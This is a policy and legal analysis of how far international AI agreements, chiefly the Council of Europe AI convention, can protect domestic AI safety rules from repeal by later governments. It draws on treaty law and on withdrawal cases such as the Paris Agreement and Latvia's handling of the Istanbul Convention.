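The table lists some common kinds of AI rule, each with the clause that comes closest to requiring it. It assumes that the convention is in force and that the country has chosen to apply the convention's obligations to companies.

| Domestic rule | Closest clause | What a later government could lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of large models before release | Art. 16(2)(g): testing "where appropriate" | Raise the size threshold, or replace the statute with guidance |
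| Duty to report serious accidents to a regulator | Art. 16(2)(e) and (f): monitoring and documentation | Repeal it, if developers still monitor and record risks |
| Ban on a particular use of AI | Art. 16(4): assess the need for a ban | Reassess, then lift the ban |
| Notice to people that they are talking to a machine | Art. 15(2): "seek to ensure" notice, as appropriate | Narrow it to fewer situations |
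| Right to complain to an authority about an AI system's effect on human rights | Art. 14(2)(c): an effective possibility to complain | Move it to another authority, but not abolish every route |
| Independent AI oversight body | Art. 26: independent oversight with adequate resources | Merge or reorganise it, but not abolish oversight or starve it of staff |

The rules at the top of the table matter most to people worried about dangerous AI, and they have the least protection. The commentary even recommends review procedures that allow bans to be reversed once the risk has fallen.

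**Oversight.** Article 26 is the convention's most useful clause against a government that keeps its AI rules but weakens their enforcement. Each party must have at least one body that oversees compliance, acts independently and impartially, and has the powers, expertise and resources for the job. A government that cut its AI inspectorate to four people would have trouble reconciling that with the text. It could still argue that it complied, because the explanatory report accepts oversight units inside government departments and lets each party choose the institution. The duty also covers only compliance with the convention, so a government that had lawfully repealed its testing rules would no longer have to oversee testing.

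**Exemptions.** The convention excludes national defence altogether. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect other international law and the party's own democratic institutions. According to the commentary, if a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that have not yet been made available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

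The research exemption matters a great deal for the most advanced AI because a company may train a powerful model and keep it in the laboratory for months, and some of the worst risks, such as theft or loss of control, could arise in that time. The convention would therefore give little or no support to a domestic rule on the security of unreleased models, although systems that come out of the research must in principle comply with the convention once available.

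**Federal states.** The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federations. A federal government that uses it must still apply the convention itself. But where its constituent states have jurisdiction and the federal constitution does not require them to legislate, it only has to recommend the convention to them. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention might well not protect the AI laws of California or New York.

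**Reporting and disputes.** Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done. A government that repealed a rule soon after its first report might therefore not have to account for the repeal in writing for years. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which consists of representatives of the member governments. It decides on the reports' format and can make non-binding recommendations. If one party thinks another has broken the convention, Article 29 provides for negotiation or any other peaceful means that both accept, so neither can take the other to court unless both agree.

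**Denunciation.** Any party can leave at any time by notifying the Council. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, which starts when the Council receives the notice. If the Council received it on 20 January, the day a new president took office, the country would be out on 1 May. In the illustrative model used earlier, such short notice would raise the net gain of withdrawal from 5 to about 7, almost equal to that of hollowing out. Few governments would need to leave, however, because they can repeal so much while remaining members.

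Stoyanova reads the convention more optimistically. She argues that its obligations are not weaker for being more abstract, because measures under it must be consistent with human rights law, and that its principles can in turn guide how that law develops. Judges could gradually give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. This is plausible for discrimination, privacy and automated decisions about individuals, where human rights courts have many cases to build on. It would help much less with a rule on testing models for dangerous capabilities, because there is no comparable case law and it may be hard to find a claimant before the harm occurs.

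### Whether the convention is in force

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, joining the EU, and no one else had done so as of late November. The convention needs three more ratifications. Bosnia is a Council of Europe member state, so at least two of these must come from other member states. If the last one arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

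The modest protection in the table is hypothetical for now, because the treaty has not entered into force. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. Companies train most of the leading models in these two countries, and neither country would be bound if the treaty entered into force tomorrow.

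### Declarations, codes and compacts

The best-known international statements on AI safety have wider political support than the convention, but they contain no legal duties at all.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build policies based on them, while recognising that national approaches could differ. The Council of Europe lists the Bletchley Declaration among the "political declarations" that inspired its negotiators. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU repeated much of this and supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes. Any of these governments could close its institute and repeal all its AI rules without breaking international law.

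The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is more specific. Its eleven points include testing models before release, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits, and protecting them against theft. If these points were domestic rules, they would cover much more of AI safety than the convention does. But the code is voluntary and addressed to the organisations that develop AI. A G7 government could repeal a testing law without going against the code, since the code does not call on governments to have one.

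The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a firmer legal basis. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so it can bind its members on matters such as dues and voting. China Daily describes the organisation's purposes as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". These are principles, and a member could repeal any AI safety rule and still claim to share them. That could change if the organisation later adopted binding standards.

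Britain hopes to produce an agreement with broader membership. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, his office named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out its four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

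The Council of Europe convention leaves rules such as incident disclosure and independent checks exposed, so a binding and precise compact could add a lot. The G20 is unlikely to produce one. It works by consensus, its leaders normally issue political statements, and its members have very different views of AI's dangers. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but, as Stanciuc notes, he has also called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX". A text that all G20 members accept will probably be looser than the rules the most cautious members want to protect.

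Britain has no general AI safety statute for the compact to protect, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before one. If Parliament later passes a stricter law than the compact requires, the next government could repeal the extra requirements, as New Zealand's next government did with its smoking ban.

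## The treaty inside domestic law, and who may end it

Suppose an AI treaty required the exact testing rule that a government wanted to protect, and the next government repealed the rule. The country would breach international law, but whether a domestic judge could restore the rule would depend on how the country's constitution treats international agreements.

### When a judge can apply a treaty

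In some countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without further legislation. Dutch courts, unusually, must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone, even if parliament passed the statute later.

In the Netherlands, a private group used a treaty to defeat a later government's weakening of a domestic rule, without any foreign government having to complain. The country banned smoking in cafés in 2008, and in 2011 a new government exempted small cafés without staff. A non-smokers' group sued under the WHO tobacco convention, the same treaty that did not protect New Zealand's generational ban. Article 8 of the convention requires effective measures to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor public places. In October 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the exemption broke this duty and that courts could not apply the exemption.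 The state had some choice of measures, but the required result was clear enough for a judge to enforce. The ruling had a modest practical effect, because parliament had already moved to end the exemption.

The group could not have done this in Britain, Canada or Australia. Courts there generally can't enforce a treaty until the legislature gives it domestic effect by statute. If a later legislature repeals that statute, judges apply the repeal. Germany makes treaties part of domestic law but gives most of them the same rank as ordinary federal statutes. In 2015 its Federal Constitutional Court upheld a tax law that overrode a treaty with Turkey.

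### The United States: self-execution and later statutes

American courts directly apply a treaty only if it is self-executing, meaning that it needs no further statute. This limit applies even though the US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", which sounds like the Dutch system.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how much this matters. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty required it to tell him. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply.

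The US Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held by six votes to three that Texas did not have to obey it. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act in the future. Congress had passed no statute to carry out the promise, and the president could not turn it into domestic law on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August.

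An AI treaty would probably fail the same test, because a duty to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures is also a promise that the political branches will act. When the Senate approves a treaty, it can remove any doubt by declaring that the treaty is not self-executing, as it has often done for human rights treaties.

Even a self-executing treaty gives way to a later statute. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, visited China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was on the ship back. The Supreme Court accepted in 1889 that the new statute violated two treaties with China, but upheld it because treaties and statutes have equal rank and the later one prevails. Courts try to read ambiguous statutes as consistent with the country's treaties, so Congress has to make clear that it intends to override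 one.

A self-executing AI treaty could therefore help protect a safety rule against a contrary agency regulation, but not against repeal by Congress.

### The European Union

EU law restrains national governments much more firmly. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state cannot override EU law with a later national statute. National judges must set the conflicting statute aside. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national law to adopt it. A party that won an Italian election on a promise to abolish the AI Act could not do so through the Italian parliament. It could leave Italy's supervisory authority short of staff, but the European Commission could then take Italy to court and ask for fines.

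This protects the Act only against national governments acting alone. The EU legislature can amend it if the Commission proposes the change and a majority in the European Parliament approves it, along with, normally, at least 15 of the 27 member states in the Council, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A political shift across several large countries can produce that majority.

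International agreements that the EU joins rank above its ordinary legislation, so in principle the Court of Justice could strike down an amendment to the AI Act that breached the Council of Europe's AI convention. But the Court will generally test EU legislation against an agreement only if the relevant clause is unconditional and precise, and the convention's requirement to take "appropriate measures" meets neither condition.

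### Four ways for the United States to make an agreement

American lawyers use "treaty" only for an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. The Vienna Convention's wider definition also covers two kinds of US "executive agreement". A president makes a congressional-executive agreement with simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and a sole executive agreement on presidential authority alone.

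Congress usually approves congressional-executive agreements in advance, through a statute that authorises the president to negotiate on some subject. It can also vote on a finished text. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, too few to approve a treaty.

| Instrument | Who must approve it | Binding internationally? | How a later president can end US participation |
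|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | In practice, by giving notice under the treaty's terms |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after negotiation | Yes | Usually by notice, though scholars dispute whether Congress must agree |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, within presidential powers | Yes | By notice |
| Non-binding arrangement | The president | No | By announcing it, or just ceasing to take part |

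These instruments differ enormously in how hard they are to make, but much less in how hard they are for a president to leave.

### Do Senate treaties last longer?

Treaties may nonetheless last longer in practice. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko examined all 7,966 agreements listed in the State Department's *Treaties in Force* series from 1982 to 2012, roughly 5 percent of which were Senate treaties. He used survival analysis, the method Thrower applied to executive orders, to compare how quickly treaties and executive agreements dropped out of the series.

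Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. From his survival curves, Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement (in his model, a defence agreement with Mexico made under Ronald Reagan) had a 14 percent chance of ending within the study period if it was a treaty and a 39 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. He also gives these chances as 15 and 50 percent, which is a little too high because those figures are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time, rather than probabilities. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which gives the same 14 and 39 percent.

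The difference remained after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. *Treaties in Force* does not separate the two kinds of executive agreement, so he also dropped up to a tenth of the agreements, always the shortest-lived, on the assumption that presidents had made these alone. That assumption worked against his finding, but treaties still lasted longer.

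Nyarko's explanation is that a president who works to win two-thirds of the Senate shows other governments that the United States is serious. If so, treaties should have the biggest advantage when the Senate is unfriendly and approval is hardest to win. His estimates imply that a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when the president had little Senate support, and 69 percent lower when support was strong. The difference is small, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

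Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many agreements end on schedule, and often a new one replaces them. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers with growing harvests wanted flexibility, and a fixed term let both sides accept the deal. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. In data like Nyarko's, an expired coffee agreement counts as a failure, although cooperation continued for decades.

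In Koremenos's own random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 included the United States. Among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a planned end. She adds that a permanent treaty can be so vague that it requires almost nothing, so its long life is weak evidence of commitment.

Her argument suits AI quite well, since negotiators can't foresee what models will do in ten years, and states might accept stricter terms in a series of short agreements. But an expiry date makes lock-in harder. If the agreement runs out while a hostile government is in office, that government can decline to renew it and doesn't have to breach it or withdraw.

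Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that an agreement's age measures its strength. *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended, so the United States could have withdrawn, the other party could have withdrawn, or both could have agreed on a replacement. The series also keeps listing agreements that a party has broken or that everyone has forgotten. Swaine also questions whether presidents choose treaties to show commitment. The Senate, not the Soviet Union, compelled the switch to a treaty for SALT II. If senators insist on treaties for agreements with large and lasting consequences, treaties may last longer because of that selection.

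The objections are strong enough that we can't treat the gap Nyarko found as a measure of how well a treaty protects against a hostile successor. A better test would count how often presidents who opposed an agreement left it, and how often they stayed because of its form. Even that would only measure how long the agreement lasts, and the domestic rule might end much sooner.

### Who may withdraw

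The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced, without asking the Senate, that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan under its one-year notice clause. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case came too early, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president. Presidents have continued to leave treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

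Congress has since tried to restrict withdrawal by statute. A law of December 2019 required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members conduct unarmed surveillance flights over one another. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional because only the president has the power to withdraw from a treaty.

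A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress, and bars spending federal money on an unauthorised exit. A president who defied it would create the direct conflict with Congress that Powell thought was missing in 1979, so a court might be more willing to decide the case. Someone would still need the right to sue, and the executive branch's reasoning about Open Skies would also apply to NATO. A president could also stay in NATO but withdraw American troops from Europe.

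British ministers can normally leave treaties without a vote in Parliament. In the *Miller* case of January 2017, the Supreme Court made an exception for leaving the European Union. It held by eight votes to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament, because EU membership was a source of domestic law and leaving would remove rights people held in Britain. An AI treaty would probably fall outside this exception. If an ordinary Act contained the testing rules, leaving the treaty would not change them. Ministers could therefore leave first and ask Parliament to repeal the Act later.

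A South African court drew a broader rule from the country's constitution. In October 2016 the government notified the United Nations that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, without first asking Parliament. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that the government needed Parliament's approval to leave, because the constitution had required that approval to join. The government revoked its notice in March.

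The British House of Commons approved the EU exit notice by 494 votes to 122 within about two weeks of *Miller*. South Africa's governing party also had a majority in Parliament, but it never passed the withdrawal bill it had introduced. Requiring a vote does little to prevent withdrawal if legislators are determined to leave, but it can matter much more if the government would rather avoid a public fight or has weak support.

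### Latvia and the Istanbul Convention

Latvia shows how a required vote can give time to opponents of leaving a treaty. In 2023 it ratified the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. According to an analysis on the legal website Verfassungsblog (2026), the Union of Greens and Farmers supported ratification only on condition that Latvia declare it would not introduce "a new understanding of sex". In September 2025 five members of parliament, most of them from the opposition party Latvia First, proposed a law to withdraw.

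The Union of Greens and Farmers, although part of the governing coalition, sided with the opposition. On 30 October, parliament voted to leave by 56 to 32, with two abstentions, DW reported. The same parliament had ratified the convention two years earlier, so a commitment can lose its majority without an election.

The withdrawal required a law signed by President Edgars Rinkēvičs, but he sent the law back to parliament. Brussels Signal's *Latvian president blocks parliament decision to withdraw from treaty on preventing violence* (2025) reported that his reasons included that leaving might conflict with the duty of loyal cooperation under the EU treaties and would open a gap while Latvia was still drafting new laws on domestic abuse. More than 10,000 people protested in Riga, and more than 60,000 signed an appeal to him.

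A Latvian president can return a law only once, so the parliament, the Saeima, could have passed it again. Instead, on 5 November, it sent the bill back to committee and set 1 November 2026 as the deadline for proposals, according to the Saeima's *Draft law on Latvia’s withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention returned* (2025). The deadline fell after the next election. *Latvia’s governing coalition is falling apart* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes the delay to pressure from the public and the president.

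The coalition never recovered, and it collapsed in 2026. The United List, which won the October election, showed little interest in reopening the dispute. One of its representatives said the convention should not take priority over defence and the economy and that divisive questions could wait, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia’s next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026). On 19 October Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs suggested a consultative referendum, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026). The constitutional lawyer Edgars Pastars said a referendum of this kind would require amending the constitution. The bill is now with the new parliament, which may debate it or leave it off the agenda, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026).

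Latvia was still a member a year after a majority voted to leave, which counts as at least a partial success for the commitment. Latvia stayed mainly because of protesters, the president and an approaching election, but the exit procedure helped by forcing the majority to act in public and giving the president a chance to intervene.

Turkey, the only country to have left the convention, had no such delay. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced the withdrawal in a decree published overnight in March 2021, although parliament had approved ratification. Women's groups and opposition parties challenged the decree, but Turkey's highest administrative court upheld it.

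### An AI agreement made by a president, by statute or by treaty

An American president who wants mandatory testing of powerful AI models to outlast the administration could make an international agreement without Congress's approval. But the president has little power to impose new duties on companies without a statute, so the domestic rule would have to rest on an executive order or on regulations under existing laws. The next president could give notice of withdrawal from the agreement, revoke the order and tell agencies to start repealing the regulations. The agreement would make this rollback somewhat embarrassing diplomatically, but it would still be fairly easy.

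If Congress instead wrote the testing duty into a statute and authorised the president to join a matching agreement, the next president could probably still leave the agreement, but the statute would remain. Leaving the Kigali Amendment, for instance, would not lift the cap on refrigerant gases that Congress enacted in 2020. But if the statute applied only while the United States belonged to the agreement, a president could end the domestic duty by leaving. Congress could also require its own approval for withdrawal, as it did for NATO, but a president might not obey.

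A Senate treaty would need 67 votes if every senator were present, while most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. The treaty would add little legal protection. It would probably not be self-executing, so Congress would have to pass a testing statute anyway. A later Congress could override the treaty, and a later president could probably withdraw from it. Other governments would have no stronger claim under international law than under a congressional-executive agreement. The treaty might still last longer because more senators from both parties had supported it, but a testing statute with the same support would have much of the same advantage.

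A president who can get 60 votes but not 67 therefore loses little by choosing a statute and a congressional-executive agreement.

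## Leaving an agreement: how often, how fast and at what cost

A president or parliament with the power to leave an agreement must still follow the agreement's exit rules to leave lawfully. The notice period is usually the most important of these rules for lock-in.

### What the law requires

Article 54 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) cites a random sample of 142 agreements, 60 percent of which had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

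A typical clause lets a state leave for any reason after six or twelve months' written notice. The notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs. Some treaties forbid states from giving notice during the first few years, or let them leave only at fixed intervals. Arms control treaties often require the departing state to give its reasons, but generally let it judge whether they are good enough.

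A state that has given notice must keep performing the treaty until the exit takes effect, and it remains responsible afterwards for any earlier breach. Many investment treaties also protect existing investments for ten years or more after exit. If a new government gave notice that it was leaving an AI treaty and the next day repealed a testing law that the treaty required, it would be in breach. But its partners might not get a ruling before the notice period ended, and by then the government would probably have no duty to restore the law.

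Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice at any time before the exit takes effect. If the notice period runs past an election, a new government can cancel the exit with another letter.

Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant's rights belong to a country's people and that a government cannot remove them by leaving. The UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. According to Helfer, North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it sent the committee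 a long-overdue report.

North Koreans gained very little from their government's failure to leave the covenant, because the government went on violating it. A hostile government that cannot leave a treaty can still breach it, or make the rule ineffective without repealing it.

Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties made it. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. Courts rarely accept this argument. Hungary used it to defend abandoning a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both grounds. It found that the political system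 was not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that the parties could have expected environmental knowledge to advance.

An election would be an even weaker ground for leaving a treaty than the fall of communism. A government could argue instead that developments in AI had made the treaty obsolete, but this argument would also be difficult because the negotiators of an AI treaty would certainly expect the technology to change.

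Easy exit weakens a commitment, but Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that states demand exit clauses as insurance against being outvoted later. Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, they find exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that need unanimity. States would probably also demand an exit clause in an AI organisation that could tighten its testing standards by majority vote. Daßler and colleagues add that lawful exit protects the leaving state from retaliation. Other parties may be entitled to suspend their obligations towards a state that breaches a treaty, but not towards one that leaves by the rules.

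### How often governments leave

Withdrawal from international organisations is rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 cases between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, and finds no recent increase. It also reports that governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and that about half of the countries that leave later return. For example, the Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977.

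The figure on threats is less reassuring than it looks, because a government may drop a threat after getting what it wanted. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and he cancelled the exit before the notice period ended. If a government used the same tactic against an AI agreement, the other members might weaken the testing rules to keep it in, and the case would still be counted as a threat that was not carried out.

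Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 (1,546 in his 2012 chapter), against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had ever lost a member this way, so the exits were concentrated in a small share of treaties.

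The two counts differ so much because they measure different things. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the American exits from the Paris climate agreement and would exclude exits from an AI treaty without its own organisation. Helfer's count covers far more agreements, but it also includes administrative exits. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old version, which hardly weakens its commitment.

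Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) covers 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt classifies 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral exits, the contentious cases in which one state leaves while others remain bound. There was fewer than one such exit for every hundred ratifications.

Even this figure is weak evidence of what a government elected on a promise to leave will do. Suppose 1,000 governments belong to an agreement and 20 of them won office promising to leave. If 15 of the 20 leave and nobody else does, the overall exit rate is 1.5 percent, but the rate among governments that promised to leave is 75 percent. Lock-in depends on the second rate, which none of these datasets measures.

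Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between nationalist or populist governments and withdrawal, so a party's general hostility to international bodies is a poor guide to whether it will leave a particular one. They also find that countries leave more often when their preferences have moved away from those of other members. But Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, points out that such differences are far more common than exits, and argues that a government also considers the resistance it expects at home, including from coalition partners who could block the decision. In Latvia, the vote to leave the Istanbul Convention was possible because a coalition partner sided with the opposition.

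### What leaving costs

Countries that leave international organisations seem to suffer for it. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings, lower investor confidence, fewer new treaties with other states and a smaller chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses are limited on average, at least for the economic organisations where this was tested. The United States and China have permanent seats on the Council, so the penalty in Council elections does not affect them.

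Schmidt measured the reaction of other governments more closely. In the 222 cases where a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, he compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty. For each country, he counted the treaties it joined each year that already included the leaver. The two groups followed similar trends before the exit. In the seven years from the exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer such treaties relative to the outsiders, whose behaviour did not change. Since the outsiders also knew about the exit, Schmidt concludes that a general reputation for unreliability cannot explain the result. He thinks governments react when a state leaves a treaty they share with it.

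The effect is small in absolute terms. In the average case, a treaty's 25 members made about 29 fewer such ratifications over seven years than the 368 otherwise expected, or just over one fewer each. Nearly half of those seven years would fall after a four-year term ended. A president who wants fewer international agreements anyway might not see this as a drawback.

Exits had a larger effect when a major power left, when the treaty had many members, or when the agreement was an organisation's charter. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects much more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did. The consequences of leaving an AI treaty would therefore depend on its design. If countries had limited dangerous AI development because their rivals did the same, an exit would threaten the remaining members' security and give them good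 reason to respond. They would have less reason if each country had only promised to regulate its own companies well.

France's break with NATO in 1966 shows how allies can respond when a country withdraws. President Charles de Gaulle pulled France out of the alliance's military arrangements and told American troops to leave the country, though France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty. US President Lyndon Johnson told his officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still pushed for harsher terms in the negotiations that followed. NATO members joined fewer multilateral agreements with France from 1966 until de Gaulle's death in 1970, but cooperation was back to its earlier level by 1972.

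Schmidt finds that across all his cases, the effect of leaving varies little with changes of leader. France may be an exception, because its recovery suggests that its partners blamed de Gaulle more than the country. If other cases were like France's, a later government could repair the damage fairly quickly, and the leader who chose to leave would bear most of it.

In a separate study, Schmidt finds that a country's exit speeds up reform of the treaty it leaves, because the remaining members adjust the treaty to keep cooperating, but slows the development of other treaties. A country that returns years later may therefore face different obligations from those it left.

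Withdrawing from an agreement may do a leader almost no political harm at home. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* that a withdrawal announcement mainly influences the leader's own supporters. American withdrawals are therefore most likely to weaken Republicans' support for particular forms of cooperation and leave most other people's views unchanged.

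### The Paris Agreement, twice

New members of the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, need at least four years to leave. A country must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice, and its exit takes effect a year after the notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notification of the second American exit, reproduces this clause.

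The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump won his first election. He announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Biden. Biden applied to return on his first day in office, and the country rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

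The clause was very effective at keeping the United States in the agreement, but it did not protect American climate rules. The Supreme Court had already put the Clean Power Plan, a regulation to limit emissions from power stations, on hold when Trump ordered a review of it in March 2017. The EPA repealed the plan in June 2019, more than four months before the president could give notice of withdrawal. The repeal did not breach the Paris Agreement, which requires each party to have a target and pursue measures towards it, but no particular measure.

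The second US exit from the Paris Agreement was much faster, because the three-year bar on giving notice had expired in February 2024. Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and gave notice a week later. The United States left on 27 January 2026, with almost three years of Trump's term remaining. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) notes that no other country has quit the agreement twice.

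The administration again changed domestic policy before the exit took effect. By January 2026 it had cancelled billions of dollars in clean energy awards and halted work on all major offshore wind projects, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026). Congress had also voted in July 2025 to end several clean energy tax credits early. One of the largest changes came about two weeks after the exit, in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. But the EPA had proposed the repeal in July 2025, and the steps US law requires for changing a regulation explain the timing better than the treaty does.

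Trump has since begun to leave the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, which will take effect a year later. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be enough, or whether the president would need another two-thirds vote. An exit can therefore also constrain later presidents, who may need the Senate's approval to reverse a withdrawal that one president may be able to make alone.

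### The WHO and the list of 66

The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the year.

Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization in July 2020. The exit would have taken effect in July 2021, but Biden revoked the notice when he took office on 20 January 2021. If Trump had given notice a year earlier, the United States would have been out before the election. In his second term, he ordered the withdrawal on his first day, stopped American funding and recalled American staff. The exit took effect in January 2026. The United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid, although Congress had made payment a condition of withdrawal, and the organisation could not make it pay.

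The exit from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, takes longer. A member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following calendar year, so the notice of July 2025 takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States has left UNESCO twice before, in the 1980s under Ronald Reagan and in 2018 under Trump, and returned in 2003 and 2023.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list is less sweeping than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list. Many of the other bodies are coalitions, funds or programmes. Some, such as the United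 Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) called the practical effect hard to measure, partly because the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies.

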